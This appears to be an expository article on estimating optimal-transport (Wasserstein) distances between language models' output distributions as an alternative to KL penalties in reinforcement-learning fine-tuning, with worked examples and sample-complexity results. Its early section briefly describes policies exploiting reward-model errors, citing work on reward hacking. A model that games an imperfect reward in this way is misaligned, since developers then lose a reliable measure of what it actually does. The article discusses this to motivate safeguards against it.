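# Estimating optimal-transport distances between language-model output distributions

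## What a transport distance between two language models measures

The Wasserstein distance, or optimal-transport distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work depends on how much probability has to move and how far. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) illustrates this with the French mathematician Gaspard Monge's example of a worker with a shovel reshaping one heap of sand into another with as little effort as possible. Monge posed the problem in 1781, and economists, logisticians and image researchers have since used it. Researchers now apply the distance to language models too, because it can be larger for a change of meaning than for a change of wording.

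A language model, seen mathematically, is a probability distribution over texts. After a prompt it puts a probability on every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, including a marker that ends the text. Multiply these along a response and the product is the probability of the whole response, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) set out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model produce responses and then raise the probability of those that score well. The model under training is known there as the policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a distribution from which one can draw samples and whose probabilities one can evaluate. The reference policy is a second, fixed model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises,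 on average over prompts,

expected reward − β × distance(policy, reference policy).

The second term is the penalty. Its weight β sets how much the reward must increase per unit of distance for the move to be worthwhile.

### Why there is a penalty, and why it is usually KL

The penalty exists because the reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Developers typically fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. A model fitted to limited data makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards them. In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then fell as the divergence grew. The paper's own result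 is that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence that training allows. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reference policy also keeps training near the region where the reward model learned its scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that choosing β is a compromise, since a heavy penalty ties the result to the quality of the reference and a light one lets the policy exploit the reward's errors.

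Developers usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, over responses sampled from the policy. It is practical because both models output token probabilities, so a single sampled response gives an unbiased estimate. The KL of whole responses also equals the sum of the expected KLs at each token, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes out, so training code can apply the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the reward is given at the end of the response and each token's penalty is β times the difference in its log-probability between the two models.

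Nobody computes this divergence exactly for whole responses either, because there are too many possible sequences, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Amini and colleagues point out that the simple sampled estimate is so noisy that it can be negative, although the true value never is. But it is right on average, unlike sampled estimates of transport distances.

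KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for each token separately, so it doesn't account for which texts resemble each other. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* and replace KL with a transport distance.

### Ground cost and transport plan

A transport distance starts from a ground cost c(x, y), the cost of turning outcome x into outcome y. For points in space, the obvious choice is the distance between them, but there is no obvious choice for texts. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) states that the set of token sequences has no natural semantic metric, and takes one from a language model's internal states. The usual solution likewise relies on a model, called an encoder, that maps each text or token to a vector (its embedding) and places similar meanings near each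 other. The distance between two embeddings then serves as the cost.

The second ingredient is the transport plan, also called a coupling. For two distributions over finitely many outcomes, it is a table of non-negative numbers. The entry in row x and column y is the amount of probability moved from x in the first distribution to y in the second. Row x must sum to the first distribution's probability of x, and column y must sum to the second distribution's probability of y. The plan's expected cost is the sum of all entries, each multiplied by its ground cost.

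Many plans satisfy the constraints, and the Wasserstein distance W1 is the lowest expected cost among them. W2 squares the costs before averaging and takes the square root of the lowest average, so it gives long moves more weight than W1 does. With finitely many outcomes, finding the best plan is a linear programme (a linear objective under linear constraints), which standard software can solve exactly if the table is not too large.

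The transport distance accounts for meaning only through its cost function. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) shows that if the cost is 0 for identical texts and 1 for any two different texts, however similar, the distance equals total variation, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Like KL, total variation registers whether two texts differ but not how much.

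### Cat, kitten, table

Na and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is given a picture of a small cat and has to name what is in it. A simplified version with three words and round numbers can be computed by hand. Let the transport cost between "cat" and "kitten" be 0.2, and the cost between "table" and either of them be 1. The reference policy answers "cat" with probability 0.9 and each of the other words with probability 0.05. Policy A moves 0.5 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten". Policy B moves 0.5 from "cat" to "table". Policy C moves only 0.1 from "cat" to "table".

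| | cat | kitten | table | KL from reference (nats) | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Policy C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

For policy A, the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.05), or about 0.99 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Table" adds nothing because its probability has not changed. Policy B gives the same sum with "kitten" and "table" exchanged, so the KL penalty is the same whether the policy calls the cat a kitten or a table. W1 is 0.1 for A, because the optimal plan moves 0.5 of the probability a distance of 0.2, and 0.5 for B, which has to move the same amount a distance of 1.

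Policy C differs from the reference in only one answer out of ten and its KL is tiny, but its W1 equals that of policy A, which differs in half of its answers. W1 gives one answer in ten that turns into nonsense the same weight as five in ten that turn into a near-synonym. Under W2, C is more than twice as far from the reference as A.

Which penalty is better depends on its purpose. If the aim is to let the policy rephrase but stop it from changing the subject, the transport distance is better because it penalizes a change of subject more than a rephrasing. But a reward model may misjudge odd phrasing as readily as odd content. KL penalizes any response that is unlikely under the reference model, whatever the response means, while a transport distance with a purely semantic cost function barely penalizes odd phrasing.

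KL is also infinite if the policy gives positive probability to a word that has zero probability under the reference. This happens for both the kitten policy and the table policy in the original figure of Na and colleagues. W1 stays finite as long as the distances between words are finite.

### The same distance as a largest gap in scores

There is a second way to arrive at W1 that never mentions moving anything. Take a function f that gives every text a score, and require that the scores of two texts never differ by more than the ground cost between them. Average the scores under the policy, average them under the reference, and subtract. W1 is the largest gap that any such function can produce:

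W1(policy, reference) = max over f of ( E_policy[f] − E_reference[f] ), with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c(x, y) for all x and y.

This is the dual form, and a function that scores outcomes in it is a dual potential. In the example, a score of 0 for "cat" and "table" and 0.2 for "kitten" satisfies the limit and gives policy A a gap of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A score of 0 for "cat" and "kitten" and 1 for "table" gives policy B a gap of 0.5. Both match the values from the transport plans. The two forms also match for any finite set of texts whose ground cost is a true distance (symmetric, zero only between identical texts, and never reduced by going through a third text). Such a set is a compact metric space, and *Convex Distance Operator Transport* (2026) states the formula for any compact metric space. For other costs, the dual form needs two functions, one for each distribution, whose sum at any pair of texts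 is at most the cost of that pair.

By the dual form, if W1 is at most δ, then no score that obeys the limit can have shifted by more than δ on average, as Chewi and colleagues stress, and the converse also holds. Let the score be the true quality of a response, which the reward model only approximates. If quality changes no faster than the ground cost, training cannot have lowered average quality by more than W1. If it can change L times as fast, the bound is L times W1. The guarantee is weak when quality changes sharply between responses that are close together. For example, "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have nearly the same embedding but very different consequences.

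A small KL is a stronger guarantee than a small W1. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean of any score between 0 and 1 can shift by at most √(KL/2), whether or not the score varies smoothly with meaning. A small KL also forces W1 to be small when the costs are bounded, since W1 is at most the largest cost times the total variation. (In the example, this bound is 0.5 for policies A and B, and B's W1 is exactly 0.5.) But a policy can have a small W1 and a large KL. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the divergences built on probability ratios as "cheap but strong", and contrasts them with distances such as W1, which are weak enough to compare distributions with no outcomes in common. Replacing KL with W1 therefore deliberately loosens the constraint, and the choice of cost determines where it loosens.

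### Why nobody can compute it exactly for whole texts

The definition can be used directly for a single next token because the vocabulary is finite and both models give a probability for every token in it. This is why the published penalty of Na and colleagues compares next-token distributions. For whole responses, a transport plan would need a row and a column for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. A policy provides samples and the probability of any given text, but not a full list of responses and their probabilities.

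That is enough for KL, because each sampled response contributes a log-ratio that depends only on that response. A transport distance has no such term, because how far a response's probability must move depends on which reference responses are nearby and how much of their probability other responses have already taken up.

Results from complexity theory suggest that no efficient method can compute the transport distance exactly for all language models. *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that computing the distance is #P-hard even between a string of independent fair coin flips and a distribution with only two outcomes. (#P is a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP.) A string of K flips takes one line to describe but has 2^K possible outcomes. The problem remains hard under the all-or-nothing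 cost, which makes the transport distance equal to total variation. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) shows that computing total variation exactly is #P-hard for two strings of independent biased flips, although their KL divergence is a sum of one easy term per flip. A language model that ignored its own previous tokens would produce strings of this kind, so an efficient exact method for all language models would also solve these problems.

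These results concern worst cases and extreme precision. The error that Taşkesen and colleagues allow shrinks exponentially with the number of flips, and their theorem does not rule out an estimate that is accurate to two decimals. Such estimates exist for total variation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work that approximates it efficiently for distributions that one can both sample from and evaluate, as one can with a language model. This is possible because total variation equals the average of max(0, 1 − reference probability / policy probability) over responses sampled from the policy, so each response again contributes one term. The formula does not hold for a graded cost, because the distance then depends on how near the texts are to each other as well as on their probabilities, and the estimator has to find out which texts are near each other.

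Practical methods therefore approximate the distance from samples, and they fall into three families. Sinkhorn estimators solve a smoothed version of the transport problem between a batch of responses from each model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses this approach to compare embeddings of human-written and generated biographies. Sliced estimators, such as the method of Kornhardt and colleagues, project the embeddings onto many lines, find the best plan on each line by sorting, and average the results. Critic-based estimators train a neural network to act as the function f in the dual form and take the gap it achieves as the distance.

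## Choosing between tokens, whole responses and hidden states

Before estimating a transport distance, a developer must choose what the transport plan moves. Published methods use next-token distributions, one vector per response, or a cloud of hidden states per response. A hidden state is the vector that a transformer language model computes at each token position. This choice determines how much the comparison depends on samples and what the distance measures.

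| Objects compared | Available exactly | Comes from samples | What the distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token distributions | Both models' probabilities for every token | Prompts and partial responses | Change in the next token, given the same text so far |
| One vector per response | The vector of any given text | Prompts and both models' responses | Change in whole responses, as far as one vector records it |
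| Cloud of hidden states per response | The cloud of any given text | Prompts and both models' responses | Change in whole responses, including the spread of hidden states within each |

### Next-token distributions

Na and colleagues sample a response from the policy, compare the two models' next-token distributions at every position along it, and add up the distances. Only the prompts and the partial responses are sampled. If the two models are identical, the exact distance is zero at every position, whatever the sample, whereas an estimate from whole responses may not be zero.

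Adding up the transport distances at each token position does not give the transport distance between whole responses. Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a medicine. The reference policy starts with "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1, and the policy reverses these probabilities. After either word, both models continue in the same way, with advice that matches the word. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, both when summed over tokens and when computed on whole responses. If "Yes" and "No" have similar embeddings, a distance of 0.2 apart, the token transport distances add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, all of it from the first word, whereas if the two complete answers are a distance of 1 apart, the transport distance between whole responses is 0.8.

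Token comparisons can also exaggerate a change. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens but mean nearly the same thing, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else.

Having the exact probabilities doesn't make the calculation cheap either. Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, use a token cost to decide which tokens a model may choose from. Their method, Top-W, keeps part of the vocabulary at each step and samples from that part, and it favours a selection that stays close in W1 to the full distribution. They prove that

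W1(full, cropped) = removed probability × W1(removed tokens, kept tokens),

where the removed and the kept tokens each have their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. For the reference policy in the cat example, removing "table" gives a distance of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Removing "kitten" gives only 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, because most of its probability moves to the nearby "cat". Under the all-or-nothing cost both removals give 0.05.

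Gholami Davoodi and colleagues still consider it infeasible to compute the exact W1 over a full vocabulary at every decoding step. Their method, Top-W, uses only the most probable tokens and replaces W1 with a bound based on each token's distance to the nearest kept token. Top-W beat earlier decoding methods in 13 of 15 combinations of model and temperature on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 8 of 15 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. These results are indirect evidence that the geometry of token embeddings is usable. Top-W also takes account of entropy and retained probability, so the embeddings may explain only part of the improvement.

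### One vector or a cloud

Comparing whole responses requires an encoder to turn each text into a vector. In a causal transformer, each hidden state depends on its own token and all earlier ones, so only the last state depends on the complete text. Some methods therefore use the last state as the response's vector. Others use mean pooling, which averages the states over all positions.

The last hidden state depends on the whole text, but much more on the end than on the rest. Kornhardt and colleagues took 5,000 texts of up to 256 tokens, replaced ten tokens in each, and measured the distance to 5,000 other texts using the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large. Without replacements, the distance was 0.97. It rose to 2.6 when they replaced tokens at the beginning, 3.8 in the middle and 23.9 at the end. A penalty based on this vector would therefore mostly compare the ends of responses.

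Mean pooling gives every position the same weight in the average but discards how the states are spread. In one dimension, a text with states −1 and 1 and a text with states 0 and 0 have the same mean. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this matters with a score between 0 and 1:

(1 − distance between the means) × distance between the spreads.

The distance between the two texts' mean token vectors and the distance between their covariances are each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They add up to a quarter of the squared W2 between Gaussian distributions fitted to the two sets of token vectors. A high score means that mean pooling hides a difference between the two texts. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average score was 0.396 for BERT, a general-purpose encoder, and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to place similar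 texts close together. Such training concentrates a text's token vectors around their mean, so averaging loses little. But it did not help every encoder, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the model it came from. Most of these Wikipedia pairs are unrelated texts. Two answers to the same prompt will often have closer means, so a small difference in spread may be a larger part of what separates them.

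Kornhardt and colleagues avoid averaging by keeping all the hidden states of a response as a cloud of points. The ground cost between two responses is then itself a transport distance between two clouds, and the policy becomes a distribution over clouds. Solving this nested problem directly takes a lot of computation, so their SOL distance uses slicing. The clouds can differ in size, but the responses have to stay separate, because pooling all the hidden states could make different models look the same. For example, one model might write half its responses in a formal style and half in slang, while another mixes the two styles evenly within every response. For the same reason, a response of 1,000 tokens is still one sample from the policy.

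Kornhardt and colleagues compared clouds with means under ten kinds of disruption, dividing each distance by its value for undisturbed text. Shuffling selected words multiplied the distance between clouds by 15.8 and the distance between means by 10.7. The distance between clouds grew by the larger factor in every test except duplicating and deleting passages, where the factors were 8.6 for clouds and 8.8 for means. Means are therefore a reasonable choice that takes less compute, and clouds mainly add sensitivity to order and structure.

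Distances between clouds from a causal encoder are more sensitive to edits near the beginning of a text, because an early edit alters every later hidden state. With the causal encoder OLMo-2-1B, shuffling a fifth of the tokens within the first 5% of each text raised the distance from 0.87 to 2.05, while the same shuffling in the last 5% raised it only to 0.91. With Dream-7B, a bidirectional encoder whose states depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones, the distance rose from 2.5 to 4.5 when tokens were shuffled at the beginning and to 4.6 when they were shuffled at the end.

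The encoder's training matters as much as the pooling. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 Large and by 2% with GTE-base, even though they kept the full cloud for both. GTE-base, which did best on Hara and colleagues' score, is therefore nearly insensitive to light shuffling. Some of that insensitivity is useful if the penalty is meant to ignore wording. But swapping two words can also reverse who did what to whom, so a developer should test the encoder on such changes before relying on it.

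All of this assumes one fixed encoder for both models' texts. Jiang and colleagues instead have the policy and the reference policy read the same stored responses, and a critic compares the hidden states that the two models compute. The comparison uses a divergence from adversarial training, not a transport distance. It measures a change in the models' internal representations, which can be large even when the outputs haven't changed. For example, if one rotates the final hidden states and applies the opposite rotation in the output layer, every token probability stays the same.

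### Different points, but how far apart?

If an encoder maps two texts to the same point, their ground cost is zero and no estimator can detect a shift from one to the other. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that causal transformers almost never map two different texts to the same last hidden state. The theorem assumes that the model's components are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), that its initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the map from texts to last hidden states is injective with probability one, meaning that any two different texts within the model's context length have different last states.

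The proof fixes two texts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. One can choose parameters by hand that give the two texts different last states, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initial parameters separate the texts with probability one. Gradient steps cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so this still holds after training. Someone can still cause collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model they tested.

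Kornhardt and colleagues extend the result to clouds, showing that different texts have different clouds. If two texts had the same cloud, the last state of one would appear somewhere in the other's cloud. By injectivity, the first text would then be the opening of the second. Since the clouds have the same number of points, the texts would be identical.

Injectivity guarantees only that different texts are more than zero apart. Numbering all texts in alphabetical order is also injective, but it puts "hot" and "hotel" close together despite their unrelated meanings. Among the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 apart in the last. Storing the weights of Phi-4-mini at 4-bit precision raised the smallest distance between prompts from 8.8 to 18.4, a change unrelated to what the prompts mean. A shift in probability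 between two responses that are 0.001 apart will be lost in the sampling noise of any practical estimate. The theorem also doesn't cover bidirectional encoders, including Dream-7B, the encoder that Kornhardt and colleagues recommend.

### Normalisation, whitening and dimension

Developers usually scale each response vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so the distance, which serves as the ground cost, is at most 2, and so is W1. Scaling limits the influence of outliers but discards any information in the vector's length.

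A few coordinates with a large spread can still dominate the distances. If one coordinate varies ten times as much as another, a typical difference along it adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues therefore whiten their token embeddings by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before scaling the vector to length 1. Whitening evens out the contributions, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including those that hold only noise. The standard deviations should come from a fixed set of texts, because recomputing them from the policy's own responses would change how distance is measured during training.

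Multiplying every ground cost by a constant multiplies W1 by the same constant, so a penalty weight β that works with one encoder will not carry over to another. Kornhardt and colleagues obtained a distance of 0.22 between two sets of undisturbed texts with GPT-2 Large and 2.5 with Dream-7B, and they compare values only within one encoder.

Larger encoders also produce longer vectors, with 3,584 coordinates in Dream-7B and 1,280 in GPT-2 Large. A plug-in estimate, which uses the exact transport distance between two finite samples in place of the distance between the distributions, generally needs more samples when the vectors are longer. Computing the hidden states of 5,000 texts on one graphics card took 376 seconds with Dream-7B and 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large. Developers often save time by cutting texts off at a fixed length. If a policy's responses change only after the cut-off, the measured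 distance is zero when the encoder is causal or receives only the shortened text.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The penalty should measure how far the policy has moved on each prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooling each model's responses across prompts before comparing them can hide this movement. Suppose two prompts ask for the capitals of France and Japan. The reference policy answers "Paris" and "Tokyo", and the policy answers "Tokyo" and "Paris". Each pool is half "Paris" and half "Tokyo", so the distance between the pools is zero, although both of the policy's answers are wrong. If the transport cost between the two names is 1, the average per-prompt distance is 1.

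The distance between pooled responses is at most the average distance per prompt, because averaging the best transport plans for each prompt gives a valid plan for the pools. Keeping the prompt attached to each response isn't enough to close the gap. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) shows that W1 between the joint distributions of conditions and outcomes (here, prompts and responses) is at most the average W1 per condition. It can be strictly smaller because a plan may move probability from one condition to another. For KL, the joint value equals the average per condition, so developers who are used to KL may not expect the problem.

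Pooling responses across prompts is reasonable for some purposes, such as testing whether a model's texts as a whole resemble human ones. Kornhardt and colleagues do this by removing the 35-token prompts before comparing continuations. A training penalty must also be sensitive to answers swapped between prompts.

The obvious correction, allowing transport only between responses to the same prompt, fails when each model gives only one response per prompt. The only possible plan then pairs those two responses, so the plug-in estimate is the average cost between two random answers, which stays positive for identical models however many prompts are used. Chemseddine and colleagues give an example in which the condition and both outcomes are independent standard normal variables. The true distance is zero, but the estimated squared cost approaches 2, the variance of the difference between two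 independent draws, as the sample grows.

The bias can be larger than the true distance. Two independent answers from the cat-and-kitten reference policy are 0.113 apart on average. This is the noise floor, the value an estimator returns for two independent samples from the same distribution. Policy A, which often says "kitten" instead of "cat", has a true W1 of 0.10. A policy that always answers "cat" gets an average estimate of 0.06, about half that of a perfect copy of the reference. The expected distance between a random answer from the policy and one from the reference is linear in the policy's probabilities, so always giving the single most central answer minimises it. Using this estimate as a penalty would therefore push the policy towards giving the same answer every time.

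One remedy is to draw several responses per prompt from each model and compute the optimal transport plan between the two sets of responses. In this example, the noise floor falls slowly, from 0.113 with one draw to 0.107 with two and 0.064 with sixteen. This requires generating many more responses for every prompt, although the reference policy's responses can be stored and reused.

The other remedy is to put the prompt into the ground cost:

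cost = distance between responses + w × distance between prompts.

At w = 0 this is the pooled distance. Chemseddine and colleagues prove that as w grows, the best plan moves less and less probability between prompts. With a finite sample of distinct prompts and one response to each, a very large w brings back the forced pairing and its bias. They also prove that the plans approach the correct per-prompt plan if w and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates, but this does not determine which w to use for a particular sample.

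In the capitals example, if the two prompts are a distance D apart, the plan can either change the answer, for a distance of 1, or move to the other prompt, for a distance of w × D. The measured distance is the smaller of the two. Swapping answers between similar prompts therefore produces only a small distance, which is harmless if similar prompts have similar correct answers. Arithmetic questions that differ in one digit are an exception. The experiments of Chemseddine and colleagues used image classes and low-dimensional measurements as conditions, so they give little guidance on choosing w for text.

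*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) includes the prompt in the transport cost by embedding each prompt and its response together. The method estimates a newer model's quality from human ratings of an older model's responses. It weights the rated examples to minimise their transport distance to the new model's examples, and needs no token probabilities from either model. The same joint embedding could be used in a penalty, but the encoder would then determine the balance between prompt and response. With mean pooling, a 5-token answer to a 495-token prompt contributes only 1% of the tokens averaged, so even a complete change of answer may barely change the embedding. Embedding the prompt and response separately lets the developer set the balance directly through w.

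## How many samples an estimate needs

Once a developer has chosen an encoder and a ground cost, the most direct way to estimate the distance is the plug-in estimate, the exact transport distance between n responses from each model. Each response has probability 1/n, so some optimal transport plan pairs each policy response with exactly one reference response. The developer finds the pairing with the lowest total ground cost, and the average cost of its pairs is the estimate of W1.

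With n responses from each model, the calculation needs a table of n² ground costs. Exact solvers take time that grows roughly as n³ (Papp and Sherlock, 2022, *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*), so ten times as many responses take about a thousand times as long. The paper's experiments used up to 1,000 samples. For a million responses from each model, the table would fill about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

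### Why the estimate is too high

Suppose two identical models answer a question with "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5, and the two answers are a distance of 1 apart. The true distance between the models is zero, but if each model answers 100 times, the numbers of "yes" answers will rarely match, and the transport plan has to move the surplus from one answer to the other. The estimated distance is 0.056 on average, which is the noise floor for this sample size, and taking four times as many samples halves it.

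The plug-in estimate of W1 is also too high on average when the two models differ. In the dual form, the scoring function with the largest gap between the true distributions is also permitted for the samples, where its gap averages exactly W1 over repeated draws. The plug-in estimate uses whichever function has the largest gap on the samples, including any accidental differences between them, so it is always at least as large as the first function's gap.

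If the models are far apart, the excess may be a small part of the estimate. But as Papp and Sherlock stress, it does not shrink to zero as the models approach each other. When the distance is used as a penalty to keep the models close, the excess can make up most of the estimate.

Repeated estimates can agree closely and all be far too high. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) compares a sample with a fixed distribution and shows that the W1 estimate from n samples has variance at most σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the sampled distribution. For embeddings of length 1, σ² is at most 1, so with 1,000 responses the standard deviation is at most 0.032, however many coordinates the embeddings have.

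### Why the error falls so slowly

In the yes-or-no example, the noise floor comes only from unequal counts. When embeddings spread over a continuous region, the samples also leave gaps. If a distribution is spread evenly over a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, and the cube is divided into 2n equal cells, then n samples can occupy at most n cells, so at least half are empty. Each cell has side (2n)^(−1/d), and a fixed share of the probability in an empty cell must travel a distance proportional to that side to reach any sample. Chewi and colleagues make this argument precise, and it holds even for the best possible placement of the n points.

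They also prove that random samples achieve this rate, by building a transport plan in stages. The plan first matches as much probability as it can within small cells, then moves the surplus within cells twice as wide, and so on up to the whole cube. In three or more dimensions the smallest cells account for most of the cost. For any distribution inside the unit cube, the expected W1 between the distribution and n independent samples is at most a constant times √d times

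- n^(−1/2) if d = 1,
- (log n / n)^(1/2) if d = 2,
- n^(−1/d) if d is 3 or more.

These rates also apply to the plug-in estimate, because its error is at most the sum of the distances between each distribution and its own sample. The smaller sample determines the rate, so a huge set of reference responses does not make up for a small sample from the policy. For W2, the rate n^(−1/d) applies when d is greater than 4.

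At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many at d = 10 and a million at d = 20. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

The rate is slow because W1 gives a guarantee for every smoothly varying score, so the estimator has to be sensitive to differences of any shape. Chewi and colleagues contrast this with a test that only compares two means, which detects a shift in the mean very accurately but misses every other change. They add that detecting a difference between two distributions is easier than measuring its size. A test based on the plug-in estimate needs a true distance well above n^(−1/d), while a better test can work with a distance of order n^(−2/d). At d = 20, halving the smallest detectable distance would take about a thousand times as many samples with the better test, instead of about a million times as many with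 the plug-in test.

### No general estimator does much better

The plug-in estimate treats the samples as the distribution. Singh and Póczos (2018) show in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* that, without further assumptions, typically no method of estimating a distribution converges at a faster rate than the samples themselves.

Estimating the distance is hardly easier than estimating the whole distribution, even though the distance is a single number. For W1, Liang (2019) proves in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* that the best possible estimator improves on the rate by at most a factor of about log n / log log n. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) independently prove a similar bound that also covers W2 in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*. For any estimator, there is a pair of distributions on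 the unit cube for which the expected error is at least of order (n log n)^(−1/d), if d is large enough for the n^(−1/d) rate to apply. At d = 20 and n = 1,000, the log n factor lowers this bound by only 9%.

Liang's proof constructs two versions of a distribution by adding a small random bump or dent to the uniform distribution in each of many cells. The sizes of the bumps are drawn from a different distribution in each version. These two distributions of sizes have the same average, average square, and so on up to a high power, but different average absolute values. The transport distance from the uniform distribution depends on the average absolute size, so it differs between the versions. But the samples are almost equally likely under both, so no estimator can reliably tell the versions apart.

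These are worst-case results, and smooth distributions can need fewer samples. If the densities have β derivatives, roughly speaking, Liang's rate becomes n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). With d = 20 and β = 1, halving the error takes 2^11 times as many samples instead of 2^20. The plug-in estimate still converges at n^(−1/d), even for the uniform distribution, which is as smooth as possible. Embedded texts are also separate points with no density, so smoothness could only hold approximately, at a coarse scale.

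The lower bounds also assume that the estimator uses only samples. Language models also provide the exact probability of any text, so the theorems do not strictly rule out a better estimator for them. But the probability of a single text is weak evidence about the total probability of its region of embedding space.

### Points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions

The noise floor is easy to calculate for points spread evenly over the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. If the policy is a perfect copy of the reference, the true distance is zero. The cosine similarity of two random points is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so nearly all pairs are about √2, or 1.41, apart.

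The transport plan pairs each policy response with a reference response that is at least as far away as its nearest neighbour in the reference sample, so the estimate is at least the average nearest-neighbour distance. Among 1,000 cosines, the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.10, which puts the nearest neighbour √(2 − 2 × 0.10) ≈ 1.34 away. With a million samples, the largest cosine is about 0.15 and the nearest neighbour is still 1.30 away. Halving the distance of 1.34 would take more than 10^200 samples.

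A policy that gives the same answer every time has a true distance of 1.41 from the reference, and its estimate is also 1.41. But with 1,000 samples, the average estimate for the perfect copy is between 1.34 and 1.41. The average estimates for the two policies therefore differ by at most about 0.07, although their true distances differ by 1.41.

### When fewer samples are enough

Real embeddings do not fill the space they lie in. A curve in 1,000-dimensional space is still one-dimensional, so samples along it leave only small gaps. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) count how many balls of diameter r are needed to cover nearly all of the probability. If this number grows like r^(−s) as r shrinks, s is the intrinsic dimension of the distribution. They prove that for s greater than 2, the error in W1 falls at essentially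 n^(−1/s), however many coordinates the vectors have.

The intrinsic dimension can also depend on the scale. Weed and Bach show that, when the largest distance in the data is scaled to 1, data within a small distance r of an s-dimensional set behave as if they were s-dimensional until n reaches about (3r)^(−s). The slower rate applies only to larger samples.

Clusters are a useful special case because responses to one prompt often fall into a few groups with the same meaning. Suppose the responses form 10 groups, each within a ball of radius 0.05, and no two responses are more than 1 apart. A transport plan can match responses within groups, moving each at most 0.1, and then move any surplus between groups. With n responses from each model, the surplus adds at most ½√(20/n) on average. For n = 1,000, the noise floor is at most 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.17, in any number of dimensions. More generally,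 Weed and Bach prove that with m groups of radius Δ, the error falls as √(m/n) until n reaches m/(4Δ²), which is 1,000 in this example. With only 16 responses per prompt, the bound on the surplus term rises to 0.56, so even well-clustered answers can have a high noise floor in small batches.

There are finitely many texts of a given length, so their distribution has dimension zero and the error must eventually fall as n^(−1/2). But Singh and Póczos give the error for k distinct points as of order √(k/n), which is uninformative when k is larger than n. For long responses, nearly every sample is a new text, and the n^(−1/2) rate applies only at sample sizes far larger than is practical.

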